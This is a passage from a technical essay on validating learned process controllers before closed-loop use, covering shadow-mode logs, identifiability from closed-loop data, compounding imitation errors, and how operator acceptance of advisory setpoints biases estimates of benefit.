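The delay can also come from outside the controller. *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control* (Zanetti, Blum and colleagues, 2026) describes an MPC controller that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tested in one of its office buildings between 2020 and 2025. When the team switched to a new way of looking up sensors and control points in a database, some queries took minutes and others hours, a delay that a test on a stored data file would have missed.

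Engineers can also find erratic recommendations in the log by comparing each recommendation with the one before it and looking for pairs of cycles with almost the same measurements but very different recommended moves. If the controller is a neural network, this often means that it had little training data for those conditions.

A shadow run can reveal only the faults that occur while it lasts. At Berkeley, a nearby wildfire led the building's operators to close the outside-air dampers fully, but the MPC controller kept planning as if outside air were available. Later, compressor failures left one rooftop unit with no cooling and another with half its capacity, and the team had to change the controller's limits to match. Both problems arose in or around live operation, and a shadow log could have shown either one only if its cause had occurred during the shadow period.

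### Conflicting constraints in the chiller project

Comparing the chiller controller with the rules was most useful for what it showed about the constraints people had given the controller. It had 59 constraints on the settings, which it could always obey, and 24 on later sensor readings, which it could obey only as far as its predictions were right. Trane and the facility managers had written the list for the project. A facility manager can easily tell whether a situation is acceptable, but these managers had never had to write down every rule in mathematical form.

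In some cycles the controller produced no answer, and the engineers found that some of the constraints contradicted each other, leaving no permitted combination of settings. This can happen even when each constraint is correct on its own. On the example column, one rule might require at least 20.5 t/h of steam whenever the temperature is low, and another might forbid changes of more than 0.2 t/h per step. If the steam is at 20.0 t/h when the temperature drops, no setpoint satisfies both rules.

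Other constraints left some choices but were too tight. Several times, the team found that the rules had chosen settings that the learned controller would also have chosen if the constraints had allowed it. Someone reading the log without accounting for the constraints would have counted these cycles as disagreements between the two controllers. Some limits on sensor readings were so tight that both the learned controller and the rules broke them. The team worked with Trane to relax or correct the constraints.

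Luo and colleagues do not report how many cycles had no permitted settings. But their method takes little effort, and a plant can use it before a learned controller exists. Engineers can check a year of records against the proposed constraints and count how often prior control broke them. If an experienced crew broke a limit every week without harm, the limit is probably wrong, or the crew knows about an exception that nobody wrote down.

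### The 2025 advisor-mode study

*Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* uses recorded data to try to estimate a controller's benefit. The process is a rotating drum in a cigarette factory, where steam and water condition tobacco leaves. The MPC controller, whose model keeps learning, has to control the hot-air temperature and the moisture and temperature of the tobacco leaving the drum.

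At each step of a recorded batch, the software gives the controller the recorded state, and the controller computes the move it would make. Its model then predicts the state that would have followed. The software discards this prediction and continues from the next recorded state, which resulted from the moves the factory actually made.

The study scores both series with the process capability index, a standard measure of quality:

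Cpk = min( (USL − μ) / 3σ, (μ − LSL) / 3σ )

Here μ is the mean of a variable, σ is its standard deviation, and USL and LSL are the upper and lower specification limits. Cpk is high when the values stay close together and well inside the limits, and factories usually want at least 1.33. For all three variables, the predicted series had a clearly higher Cpk than the recorded one.

The recommended moves were never applied to any tobacco, so the improvement is only a model prediction. The controller picks the moves that bring the model's predictions close to the target, and the same model is then used to score those moves. If a model of the example column wrongly predicted that less steam raises the temperature, its controller would cut the steam whenever the column was cold and still score well, because the model would predict that the temperature would recover.

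The comparison also favors the predictions because measured values include disturbances that predictions leave out. In the column's log, the predicted temperatures are all closer to normal than the measured ones, even though both result from the steam the PI controller applied. If the log were scored like the tobacco batches, it would show an improvement with no change in the steam. A model that keeps learning can correct for a steady offset, but not for a disturbance that has not happened yet.

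Two details of the setup weaken the result further. The controller had to stay within about 10 percent of the input the factory had actually used at that step, which it would not know in advance in live operation. The design calls for estimating that input from similar past situations, but this test did not do so. Also, two of the model's seven inputs, the moisture of the incoming tobacco and the water added so far, are measured disturbances. As the paper states the optimization, the controller chooses all seven, so part of the predicted gain could come from assuming more favorable values for these two than the factory measured.

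The study shows that the controller can compute moves from real factory data, and its plots show corrections in a sensible direction. The phrase "significant potential" in its conclusion is fair if readers take it as a reason to run a live trial, not as the result of one.

Recorded data can be enough when the question is narrow. *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies* (2026) tunes a single gain for policies that control robot arms. The gain computed by applying a policy to recorded demonstrations came within 0.05 of the one computed from actual runs, and both gave about the same success rate. The policies presumably behave much like the demonstrations, so the recordings cover most of the situations they get into. Plants usually buy a learned controller to control the process differently than before, so their recordings may cover fewer of the situations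 it would get into.

### How to read disagreement

A difference between the two controllers may be an error or the intended improvement, and its size doesn't show which. If they always agreed, the new controller would offer no improvement. Lademann and colleagues warn that even a learned controller that performs well may run equipment in patterns very different from the familiar rules, which may make operators less willing to accept it. At Yokkaichi, operators phoned to ask whether they could stop a controller that, according to the companies, was working well.

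One valid setpoint from the chiller project looks like a mistake. The supply water was not allowed to be warmer than 45°F, and the learned controller set a chiller to 47°F. That chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the supply pipe, so the 47°F setpoint produced water at 45°F, exactly at the limit. The controller had learned the offset from the data. A reviewer who saw only the two setpoints would have rejected the move, and a clamp at 45°F on the chiller setpoint would have blocked it.

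Reviewers therefore need to examine individual disagreements along with the measurements behind them. Grouping the disagreements by operating condition helps, as does starting with large or recurring gaps. Checks on the sensors, the constraints and the direction of the model's response will explain some of them. For the rest, an experienced operator may know a reason for the existing practice that is missing from the data, such as a pump that vibrates at high flow. If nobody knows of one, the recommendation may be an improvement, but reviewers cannot confirm this from the log because prior control never made that move. They also cannot tell from the log whether a series of such moves would be stable.

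The chiller controller often set a lower temperature for the cooling-tower water than the rules did. Colder water takes more power in the towers but reduces the chillers' work, so total power could rise or fall. Because the learned controller had run the plant, the engineers could check by comparing a few periods with similar weather, load and equipment in service. In those periods, the lower setpoints coincided with lower total power. A shadow log from the same plant would have contained the lower setpoints, but not the power readings needed to show that they were justified.

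## Why shadow mode cannot show closed-loop behavior

In shadow mode, a learned controller's moves are logged but not applied to the plant. Engineers therefore cannot tell from the log whether the controller and the plant would be stable together. They often cannot work out how a move affects the process either, because the existing control moved the plant in too regular a pattern. The log also contains no record of the conditions the learned controller would create once it controlled the plant.

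### Harmless advice from an unstable controller

Suppose the learned controller on the example column follows a very simple rule:

u[k] = −3 x[k]

For every degree that the column is too cold, the rule raises the steam setpoint by 3 t/h from its normal 20 t/h. During the shadow run, prior control keeps the temperature within 0.1 °C of normal, so the recommendations stay within 0.3 t/h of the normal steam flow. That is less than the 0.6 t/h by which the PI controller moved the steam during an ordinary feed change, so a reviewer would have no reason to object.

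In closed loop, the recommended steam reaches the column. Putting the rule into the column's equation, x[k+1] = 0.779 x[k] + 0.442 u[k−1], gives

x[k+1] = 0.779 x[k] − 1.326 x[k−1]

The usual way to find out whether a disturbance dies out is to look for solutions of the form x[k] = z^k. They exist when

z² − 0.779 z + 1.326 = 0

The two roots are 0.39 ± 1.08i. Their modulus, the factor by which a swing grows at each step, is √1.326, or 1.15, so the swing doubles about every 25 minutes. If the temperature starts 0.1 °C above normal, it is 0.16 °C too low after 15 minutes, 0.33 °C too low after 40 minutes and 0.66 °C too low after 65 minutes. After two hours the swings reach roughly 3 °C.

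When the column is too warm, the controller cuts the steam, but the dead time delays the effect. The next reading is still warm, so the controller holds the steam down for another step. By the time the temperature falls, too little steam has gone in, and the controller overcorrects by adding too much.

For a general gain g, with u[k] = −g x[k], the equation becomes z² − 0.779 z + 0.442 g = 0. When g is above about 0.34, the roots are a complex pair whose product is 0.442 g, so each has modulus √(0.442 g). This modulus is below 1, and the loop is stable, only if g is below 1/0.442, or about 2.26. When g is positive but below about 0.34, both roots are real and smaller than 1, so the loop is also stable.

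| Gain | Largest recommendation in shadow mode | Growth factor per step | Swing in closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 t/h | 0.66 | Halves about every 8 minutes |
| 2 | 0.2 t/h | 0.94 | Halves about every 56 minutes |
| 2.26 | 0.23 t/h | 1.00 | Continues at the same size |
| 3 | 0.3 t/h | 1.15 | Doubles about every 25 minutes |

In the shadow log, the outputs of a controller with a gain of 2 and one with a gain of 3 differ by at most 0.1 t/h. The gain of 2 also leaves little stability margin. If the column's response to steam rose from 2 to 2.3 °C per t/h, as might happen at a lower feed rate, the controller with a gain of 2 would become unstable, like the one with a gain of 3.

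A training algorithm could easily arrive at a gain of 3. Under this kind of rule, a steady disturbance leaves a lasting error of 1/(1 + 2g) of its original size, which is a third at a gain of 1 and a seventh at a gain of 3. A reward that penalizes temperature error therefore favors the higher gain. In a simulator that left out the dead time, the stability limit would be about 4.0, and the loop would settle within a few steps at a gain of 3. On the real column, a clamp would keep the swing from growing forever but would not make the loop stable.

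A neural network has no single gain, but engineers can estimate its gain around a given condition by changing the temperature input slightly and noting how much the recommendation changes. They can then repeat the calculation above if they know how the column responds to steam, which they may not be able to determine from the log.

### Logs that do not reveal what a move does

The problem is easiest to see on a plant without dead time:

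x[k+1] = a x[k] + b u[k]

Suppose prior control always sets u[k] = −c x[k]. Then u[k] + c x[k] is zero in every row of the log, and an analyst can add any multiple λ of it to the model without changing a single prediction:

x[k+1] = (a + λc) x[k] + (b + λ) u[k]

The data determine only the combination a − bc, so b, the effect of the move, could have any value. The table shows four models that fit the same log equally well when c is 1, and what each predicts for a controller with a gain of 3.

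| a | b | Next temperature under prior control | Next temperature under u = −3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.779 | 0.442 | 0.337x | −0.547x, settles |
| 0.337 | 0 | 0.337x | 0.337x, settles |
| 0.137 | −0.2 | 0.337x | 0.737x, settles |
| 1.337 | 1 | 0.337x | −1.663x, grows |

The true model is in the first row. In the second, steam has no effect, and in the third it cools the column. According to the last model, the column would run away without control, and the learned controller would make it oscillate more and more widely. Another year of data or a larger neural network would not help identify the true model. Feed disturbances do not help either, because the steam follows the temperature in the same fixed proportion, whatever caused the temperature to change.

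The early models in the chiller project had a version of this problem because the rules that ran the plants were deterministic. The models predicted well but ignored their action inputs. After sensitivity tests exposed this, Luo and colleagues cut the input measurements from 176 to 50 and gave different groups of predictions different inputs. The model still did not learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected total energy use, although those pumps use a lot of power.

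To solve this, the team dropped the rules' data and trained only on data from the learned controller's own operation, even though they had about ten times as much data from the rules. The learned controller sometimes chose actions for which its models' predictions differed, so its data covered a much wider range than the rules' data. The team hypothesized that strong correlations in the rules' data had hidden the effect of the pumps. They did not run the old and new training methods side by side, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A project still in shadow mode does not have this option, because its learned controller has not yet operated the plant.

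Dead time can bring the missing information back. If the steam takes one step to act and prior control is still u[k] = −c x[k], the log follows

x[k+1] = a x[k] − bc x[k−1]

Random disturbances make the current and previous temperatures vary separately, so an analyst can estimate a and b separately, but only if the analyst already knows about the dead time. A model that also takes the previous temperature as an input can attribute the effect of the steam to that temperature instead, and the ambiguity returns.

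A more complicated prior controller also helps. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) states the general rule that analysts cannot identify the process with constant feedback and no outside disturbance, and that an accurate result needs feedback of a sufficiently high order. The PI controller on the example column meets this requirement for a simple model, since its moves depend on past errors as well as the present one. But each PI move equals the previous move plus a fixed combination of the last two temperatures, so a neural network that takes all of these as inputs can again attribute the effect of one to the others. Flexible models, which plants often choose because they assume little about the process, are therefore the most prone to this problem.

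Physical knowledge can make up for part of the missing variation. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (Anantharaman, Gonzalez Rojas and colleagues, 2025) studies a heat exchanger that slowly fouls while its controller compensates. It shows that the complete model cannot be recovered from the plant's records without deliberate changes to the setpoint and inlet temperature. With a known energy balance and a simple proportional controller, however, the records are enough to find the heat transfer coefficient, the one quantity that fouling changes. A neural network built around the energy balance learned this coefficient in simulation. This approach relies on the equations being correct about whatever the data cannot determine.

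The most direct remedy is to add small test moves d[k] to prior control, so that u[k] = −c x[k] + d[k]. Then u[k] + c x[k] equals d[k] instead of zero, and only models with the right b still fit. If the test moves are random, have a typical size s and are independent of the temperature, the standard error of the estimate of b is about

σ / (s √N)

where σ is the size of the random error in one prediction and N is the number of steps. On a version of the column without dead time, take σ = 0.1 °C and test moves of 0.1 t/h up or down. One day has 288 steps, so the standard error is about 0.06. That is good enough to tell a true b of 0.442 from zero or from a negative value. With c = 1, the moves would disturb the temperature by only about 0.05 °C.

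### Conditions that the controller creates

The third gap remains even if the log contains many informative moves. Prior control produced every condition in the log, and the learned controller would produce others. In the unstable example, the temperature leaves the recorded range of 0.1 °C within 15 minutes. A neural network would then be working from measurements unlike those it had received before, and its recommendations could be worse than the ones reviewers had checked.

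Researchers know this problem best from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that a learned policy influences the inputs it later receives, which violates the standard statistical learning assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. They showed that errors can compound, and their bound on how much worse the policy performs than the expert grows with the square of the task's length.

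In a simple worst case, the expected number of wrong moves grows with the square of the number of steps. A policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step under familiar conditions, but one mistake takes it into unfamiliar conditions, where every later move is wrong. A mistake at the first of T steps makes all T moves wrong, one at the second makes T − 1 wrong, and so on, which adds up to about εT²/2 expected wrong moves. A controller that acts every 5 minutes makes 288 moves a day. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, it would average 0.3 mistakes a day if no mistake led to others, but about 40 in the worst case. Engineers can estimate ε from the shadow log, but the log doesn't show how the plant recovers from the controller's mistakes.

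Most plants are more stable than this, because a column with steady steam tends to drift back towards normal by itself. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such stability does not always prevent compounding errors when actions can take any value, as a steam flow can. The paper constructs systems that settle by themselves and have a smooth, stabilizing expert. On these systems, any smooth, deterministic policy that learns only from the expert's records can still have an error that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

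The proof combines all three gaps. It uses two possible processes, each with an expert that stabilizes it but would destabilize the other. The real process cannot be identified from the records. A policy that did nothing would be safe on both processes, but it would not imitate the expert. In a simulation of such a system, sending no input eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

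These are deliberately constructed worst cases, and a distillation column may be nothing like them. The same paper also proves that plain imitation works if the expert's records cover a sufficiently wide range of conditions. *Multi-Task Imitation Learning for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2022) notes that a low error on expert-controlled data does not immediately imply anything about closed-loop performance, but it bounds the closed-loop error for linear systems under certain assumptions. These include random disturbances that affect every part of the process, and random noise in the expert's own moves, which has much the same effect as deliberate test moves.

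Most learned controllers in plants are not imitators, so they will leave the recorded conditions sooner, and partly on purpose.

### Evidence from a prosthetic leg and from driving

*End-to-End Control of a Powered Knee-Ankle Prosthesis* (Shim, Nuesslein and colleagues, 2026) compares the offline and live results of a neural network trained to control the knee and ankle of a prosthetic leg. Four people, one with an above-knee amputation, walked with the prosthesis. The researchers first fed the network sensor recordings made while a conventional controller was running the leg, which amounts to shadow mode. Then they let the network run the leg and compared both sets of results with the conventional controller, using R², a measure of agreement that is 1 for a perfect match.

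| Quantity | R² on recordings | R² in live use |
|---|---|---|
| Ankle angle | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Ankle torque | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Knee angle | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Knee torque | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The typical error in the ankle angle rose from about 1 degree to 3 degrees. The researchers attribute this to small early deviations that came back as inputs and compounded. The knee angle hardly changed, so good offline agreement sometimes carries over, but the offline scores did not distinguish the two angles. The knee torque disagreed from the start, probably because the training data came from many controllers with different settings.

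Shim and colleagues conclude that offline accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for reliable live use. Their knee torque result casts doubt on whether it is necessary, since people could walk with the leg anyway. A new controller can also depart from the old one without making people walk badly. The study had four participants, so the size of the drop at the ankle is uncertain. Still, a plant could copy the design by comparing the same quantities in shadow mode and during the first hours of closed-loop control.

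Self-driving research has much more data, because many teams test the same planning software both on recorded drives and in simulators where its decisions move the car. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives four reasons why the two kinds of score differ. Tests on recorded drives score a planner in situations that the human driver created. They often penalize a reasonable action because the human chose another one. They usually leave out the reactions of other road users. Closed-loop results also depend on details that the recordings may not capture, such as the lower-level controller that turns a planned path into steering. All four reasons have counterparts in a plant, where neighboring control loops and operators react to a change in steam, and where a badly tuned flow loop can follow a good setpoint poorly.

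A planner's score on recorded data can differ greatly from its score in closed loop. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) tested planners on nuPlan, a benchmark based on 1,282 hours of real driving. On recordings, a learned planner called UrbanDriver scored 0.90, and a simple rule-based planner that mainly keeps its distance from the car ahead scored 0.30. In closed loop, the rule-based planner scored higher, 0.76 to 0.67, when the simulated traffic reacted to the car. The simulated vehicles followed similar rules, which may have favored it, but it also scored higher, 0.73 to 0.68, when the other cars repeated their recorded movements. Learned planners have improved a great deal since, so the comparison is now more useful as evidence of the limits of recorded tests than as a measure of learned planners.

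Better open-loop measures predict closed-loop performance more accurately, but they can still misrank a system. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) matched published results from two benchmarks. The distance between the planned and recorded paths was a poor predictor of closed-loop performance, with a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven systems. A score that combined collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort had a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. However, a system called SafeDrive had the best results for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, came third on the combined score, and fell to fifth in closed loop. The paper attributes this to SafeDrive's caution. Driving slightly too slowly matters little over 4 recorded seconds, but over a whole route the car misses a green light, falls behind and may run out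 of time.

Eight systems are a small sample, and the researchers do not claim to have proved the cause. For plants, the result suggests replacing the average gap between recommended and actual moves with measures closer to the plant's goals, then checking those measures against later closed-loop results. A vendor with dozens of installations could do this check, which may work best when comparing versions of one design. Wang and colleagues cite work by Waymo in which errors on recordings predicted closed-loop failures within one family of models, but not across families.

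### What other methods can recover

Off-policy evaluation uses the records of an old policy to estimate how well a new one would perform. Its basic form, importance sampling, weights each recorded sequence of moves by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, so sequences that are more likely under the new policy count for more. The method accounts for the long-term effects of moves without a model of the process, but it needs overlap, meaning that the old policy must sometimes have made the moves that the learned controller would make in the same conditions. If the PI controller always responds to a given history with 20.4 t/h, reweighting its records cannot show what 20.8 t/h would have done.

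Overlap also shrinks quickly as the sequence of moves gets longer. Suppose prior control chose at random among three steam setpoints at each step, and the learned controller would always choose the highest. A third of the recorded moves would match. But the column takes about 21 steps to settle fully after a move, and only one 21-step sequence in about 10 billion (3²¹) would match at every step. Methods that use a fitted model or value function need fewer matches, but they rely on the fitted estimate of b where the data are missing.

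Manual operation provides some natural overlap, because different shifts run the same column differently. But operators may act on things nobody records. If an operator adds steam because it is snowing, the records will link extra steam with a cold column, and the estimate will be wrong unless the analyst knows about the snow. Luo and colleagues avoided off-policy training, partly because of its known problems with recorded data. Instead, they retrained their model every day so that the latest data from the live plant would keep correcting it.

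Closed-loop simulation restores the feedback, because the learned controller's moves change the simulated temperature and the controller must then respond to that change. A correct simulator of the column would show within an hour or two of simulated time that the gain of 3 is too high. But the result depends on the simulator. The highest stable gain is about 4.0 with no dead time, 2.26 with 5 minutes, and about 1.55 with 10 minutes. A team should therefore test a range of dead times and process gains, not only its best estimates. If it fitted the simulator to closed-loop records, it should also test other models that fit those records equally well. Guan and colleagues say this kind of test shows how a system interacts and recovers, but not that the simulator matches the real world.

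Small test moves on the live plant provide the missing information about b, so the team can calculate whether a proposed controller would be stable. The calculation assumes that the plant responds in the same way to larger moves and in other seasons. The test moves must also be large enough to affect the process. A change of 0.1 t/h is 0.5 percent of the normal steam flow, and a valve that sticks by 2 percent may not respond to it. Plants that kept step-test data from an old MPC project may already have what they need, if the equipment has not changed much since.

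A short closed-loop trial tests the feedback but can miss a slow instability. At a gain of 2.4, the column is unstable, but its swings take about two hours to double. In a 30-minute trial, they would grow by less than 20 percent, which ordinary noise could hide.

Ross and Bagnell tested a more gradual approach on two video games. Their method shifts from the expert's policy to the learned one over several rounds of training. A plant could do something similar by applying a weighted average of the two controllers' moves. Suppose the column's existing controller has a gain of 1 and the learned controller has a gain of 3. With a weight α on the learned controller, the combined gain is 1 + 2α, and the loop becomes unstable when α passes 0.63. Disturbances start to last longer well before that. The time a swing takes to halve rises from about 8 minutes at α = 0 to almost an hour at α = 0.5, and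 engineers can measure this increase while the column is still stable.

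## Advice and operator-approved setpoints

In advisory mode, operators type in the recommendations they accept. In operator-approved mode, the software writes each value after an operator approves it. Either way, some of the controller's moves now reach the real process, so engineers can measure their effects. But operators choose which moves to apply, and those choices affect every result from this stage.

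### From the screen to the valve

Suppose the learned controller on the example column recommends 20.8 t/h of steam. In advisory mode, the operator might mistype this as 28.0, but the software needs no write access to the control system, so a software fault cannot move the valve by itself. Operator-approved mode removes the typing errors but needs a write connection, through which a fault could send a value that nobody approved.

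Advice also goes out of date. On the column, a new recommendation replaces the old one after 5 minutes. In operator-approved mode, the software can cancel an expired recommendation or check the latest measurements before it writes the value. In advisory mode, nothing stops an operator from entering a value that was right ten minutes ago. Operators have more time to act on advice about slower decisions, such as when to clear coke from heater tubes. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* describes such advice, with predictions that change every two hours and a cleaning cycle that lasts 28 to 30 days.

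The screen can be simple. *Shadow operator* (2023), which describes a training system for air separation plants, shows the current value of each manipulated variable beside the value recommended for the next manual move. To judge the move, an operator also needs the measurements behind it and the expected result. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing language models that advise plant operators, scores a proposed action separately from the diagnosis that led to it. A model can diagnose a fault correctly and still propose an action the operator has no authority to take.

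Some vendors sell advice and closed-loop control as versions of one product. The advisory version of a cement kiln controller from Siemens warns operators of changes in the firing process and suggests countermeasures. The closed-loop version carries out its instructions directly and notifies the operator.

The log should record when each recommendation appeared, what the operator did, which value reached the process and, after a refusal, the reason. It should separate refusals from recommendations that expired unanswered, because an operator busy with another problem, such as a pump failure, may let a recommendation expire without evaluating it.

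### A loop closed through a person

Once operators carry out some of the advice, the loop is partly closed, but the operator may delay, shrink or round the moves.

Rounding creates a dead band. If the operator enters steam setpoints to the nearest 0.5 t/h, every recommendation less than 0.25 t/h from 20 t/h is entered as 20. A rounding error of 0.25 t/h shifts the settled column temperature by 0.5 °C.

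The operator's delay and caution can change whether the loop is stable. The table uses the rule from the previous section, which multiplies the temperature error by a gain to get the change in steam. A five-minute delay has the same effect as five more minutes of dead time.

| Controller's gain | How the moves reach the column | What happens to a swing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Automatically, in full | Halves about every 56 minutes |
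| 2 | By hand, in full, 5 minutes late | Doubles about every 45 minutes |
| 3 | Automatically, in full | Doubles about every 25 minutes |
| 3 | By hand, half of each move, without delay | Halves about every 17 minutes |

A slow operator can therefore make a usable controller look unstable. It is worse for a rollout when a cautious operator hides instability, because the controller with a gain of 3 could then run well for months in advisory mode and start to oscillate on the day the loop is closed. Engineers can catch this by comparing the recommended setpoints with the ones operators entered. If operators regularly halve the recommended changes, the trial has tested a gentler controller than the one the plant intends to run.

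Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model partly followed advice as a mixture of two policies:

π_eff = θ π_alg + (1 − θ) π_base

Here π_alg is the algorithm's policy, π_base is the person's existing practice, and θ is the adherence level, between 0 and 1. The mixture can do better than either policy alone. It can also do far worse than both, even if the person rarely departs from the advice, because the algorithm computes its moves on the assumption that the person will carry out all of them. Partial adherence can cause the same problem within one recommendation. If the controller advises more feed and more steam, and the operator accepts only the feed, the column ends up colder than if the operator had accepted both or neither. Operators should therefore approve or refuse such moves as a set.

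Designers can account for the operator when computing advice. *Predictive control of a human-in-the-loop network system considering operator comfort requirements* (Sadowska, Maestre and colleagues, 2023) does this for an irrigation canal in Iran, more than 40 km long, with hand-operated gates. Its MPC controller plans when each operator should travel, take a measurement and adjust a gate, allowing for travel times and rest breaks. In simulation, it met the operating goals better than earlier methods but needed more computation. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes the probability that a person follows the advice, and lets the machine withhold advice except at critical moments.

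These methods suit a plant that will keep a person in the loop, but they are risky as a step towards closed-loop control. If operators halve every move, a controller that has learned to compensate will recommend moves twice as large. On the column, it might use a gain of 3 to get the effect of 1.5, and the loop would become unstable as soon as software carried out the moves in full.

### Google's move from advice to direct control

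Google used recommendations in its data centers before it let a learned controller act. *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on historical sensor data. One group of networks predicted the building's energy overhead, and two others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that the recommended actions would stay within limits. The team switched the recommendations on and off in a live data center and reported that cooling used 40 percent less energy with them on.

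Two years later, Gamble and Gao (2018) reported in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that operators had learned some better practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. Google then gave the system direct control, with a new decision every 5 minutes. Operators could leave AI control at any time.

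For the example column, a recommendation every 5 minutes adds up to 96 in an 8-hour shift. If an operator takes 30 seconds to read, judge and enter each one, a single steam setpoint takes up 48 minutes of the shift. The advice probably added less work at ENEOS Materials, where operators typed in accepted advice for six months, because they had already been adjusting the valves about every 15 minutes.

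Direct control started with a 12 percent improvement and reached about 30 percent after nine months. These figures are not directly comparable with the 40 percent reported for advice in 2016, which is the cut in cooling energy during tests at a live site. The later figures compare energy per ton of cooling with a historical baseline. Google also restricted the direct-control system to a narrower range of operation. Gamble and Gao do not report how often operators refused the advice or how often it was wrong. Their account explains why operators wanted to stop carrying out recommendations by hand, but contains little evidence from the advisory period that the system was ready to act alone.

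### How much advice operators accept

Some of the most detailed acceptance figures come from mining and steel. McKinsey's *Inside a mining company's AI transformation* describes an advisory model that the consultancy helped Freeport-McMoRan build in 2018 for a copper mill in Bagdad, Arizona. The model recommended control settings every 12 hours, and later every 3 hours. Metallurgists decided which recommendations to accept and passed those to the shift supervisors and operators. When the metallurgists rejected one, they typed the reason into the system, and the team reviewed these notes every day. Questionable recommendations exposed faulty sensors and flaws in the model's logic. By early December, the metallurgists were accepting more than 80 percent of the recommendations.

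However, staff acceptance did not reliably predict benefit. Many of the recommendations that staff followed in the first weeks brought little or no gain. They most resisted the recommendation to feed the mill faster, which would let the ore stockpile fall below its traditional minimum. Nobody knew whether that minimum helped. When the team tried the higher rate on October 19, copper production immediately rose 5 percent.

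Mill staff also began to guess what the model would recommend and apply it first. If the system counts the matching recommendation as accepted, the acceptance rate rises even though the advice changed nothing. It is better to count only recommendations that differ from the current settings.

Managers can also raise the share of recommendations that operators follow. At Tata Steel's plant in Kalinganagar, India, a model advised operators on heating molten steel to within a 15-degree range before casting. According to McKinsey's *How a steel plant in India tapped the value of data*, the share rose from 60 to 85 percent in a couple of months. Meanwhile, managers tracked who used the model and celebrated the most devoted users. Operators may have followed more of the advice because they came to trust the model or because they wanted to please their managers.

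An earlier version at the same plant worked well until the mix of steel orders changed. It then produced faulty recommendations, and the operators stopped following them. A falling acceptance rate can therefore be an early sign that a model no longer fits the plant. In closed loop, the faulty settings would have reached the process unless an automatic check had stopped them.

Adoption rates also depend on what they count. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026), a study of recommended transfers outside the process industries, reports that adoption, measured as the share of the total amount transferred that followed accepted advice, rose from 24 to 74 percent after a new system went into service. The paper warns that this figure is not the share of recommendations accepted and does not measure benefit. If a plant measured adoption by the size of each move, one large accepted move could similarly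 outweigh dozens of small refused ones.

### Why operators refuse

Operators sometimes have information that the algorithm lacks. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study of Alibaba's warehouses in which workers packed orders into smaller boxes than the software recommended, because the software did not account for items that fold. They also cite a field experiment in which merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode 71 percent of a tool's recommendations. Profitability fell by 5.8 percent overall, but overriding helped for products early in their life, for which the tool had little sales history. Similar cases arise in a process plant after a change of feedstock or equipment, when operators have seen conditions that the training data does not yet cover.

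Fear of a costly failure is another reason. McKinsey's *AI*, an article on processing plants, describes a zinc smelter where slag froze at 1,100°C. Operators did not trust the controllers, so they set the temperature by hand and kept it well above that point. After improvements to the controls, the average temperature fell by 22°C. The extra heat had cost money every day, but operators would probably have been blamed only for frozen slag.

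Partnership on AI's *Tata Steel Europe*, a 2018 case study of a steelworks in the Netherlands, reports that operators took pride in their own expertise and were reluctant to rely on models that nobody could fully explain. Their trust grew when a model correctly warned of a breakdown, or when data scientists worked inside the plant and explained the recommendations in the operators' terms. The researchers interviewed managers and data scientists but no operators, so this account of the operators' views is second-hand.

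One response is to choose controllers that behave more like the operators. Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, describe a system that their company, Liveline Technologies, runs in automotive plants. They score each new control policy as

S = 0.3 R + 0.2 Cpk − 0.5 |Δ|

where R is the reward, Cpk is the process capability index, and Δ is the average difference between the policy's setpoints and the ones the plant actually used. In a six-month trial without the last term, operators overrode 23 percent of the policies, although all had passed the accuracy and capability tests. The trial covered only 15 policies at one plant, and since 23 percent of 15 is not a whole number, it is unclear exactly what the percentage counts.

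The last term makes refusals less likely by penalizing any departure from existing practice, whether a mistake or an improvement. At Bagdad, a score like this could have ruled out the faster feed rate. As the paper defines Δ, differences above and below the plant's setpoints also cancel out, so a policy that swings widely around the usual value could still score well.

### Why accepted advice looks too good

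Suppose a plant runs calmly for 80 percent of its hours and is disturbed for the other 20 percent. Operators accept 90 percent of the advice in calm hours and 25 percent in disturbed ones. The advice saves 5 percent of the energy in calm hours and wastes 5 percent in disturbed ones. Over 1,000 hours, with one recommendation an hour, the results are:

| Condition | Hours | Hours with accepted advice | Effect of following the advice |
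|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 800 | 720 | Saves 5% |
| Disturbed | 200 | 50 | Loses 5% |

About 94 percent of the accepted advice (720 of 770 hours) comes from calm hours. If energy use is otherwise the same in every hour, the average saving in the accepted hours is

(720 × 5% − 50 × 5%) / 770 = 4.4%

In closed loop, the controller would also act in the hours when operators had refused its advice, and the saving would be

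(800 × 5% − 200 × 5%) / 1,000 = 3%

A team that reports only accepted moves would promise almost half as much again as the plant would get.

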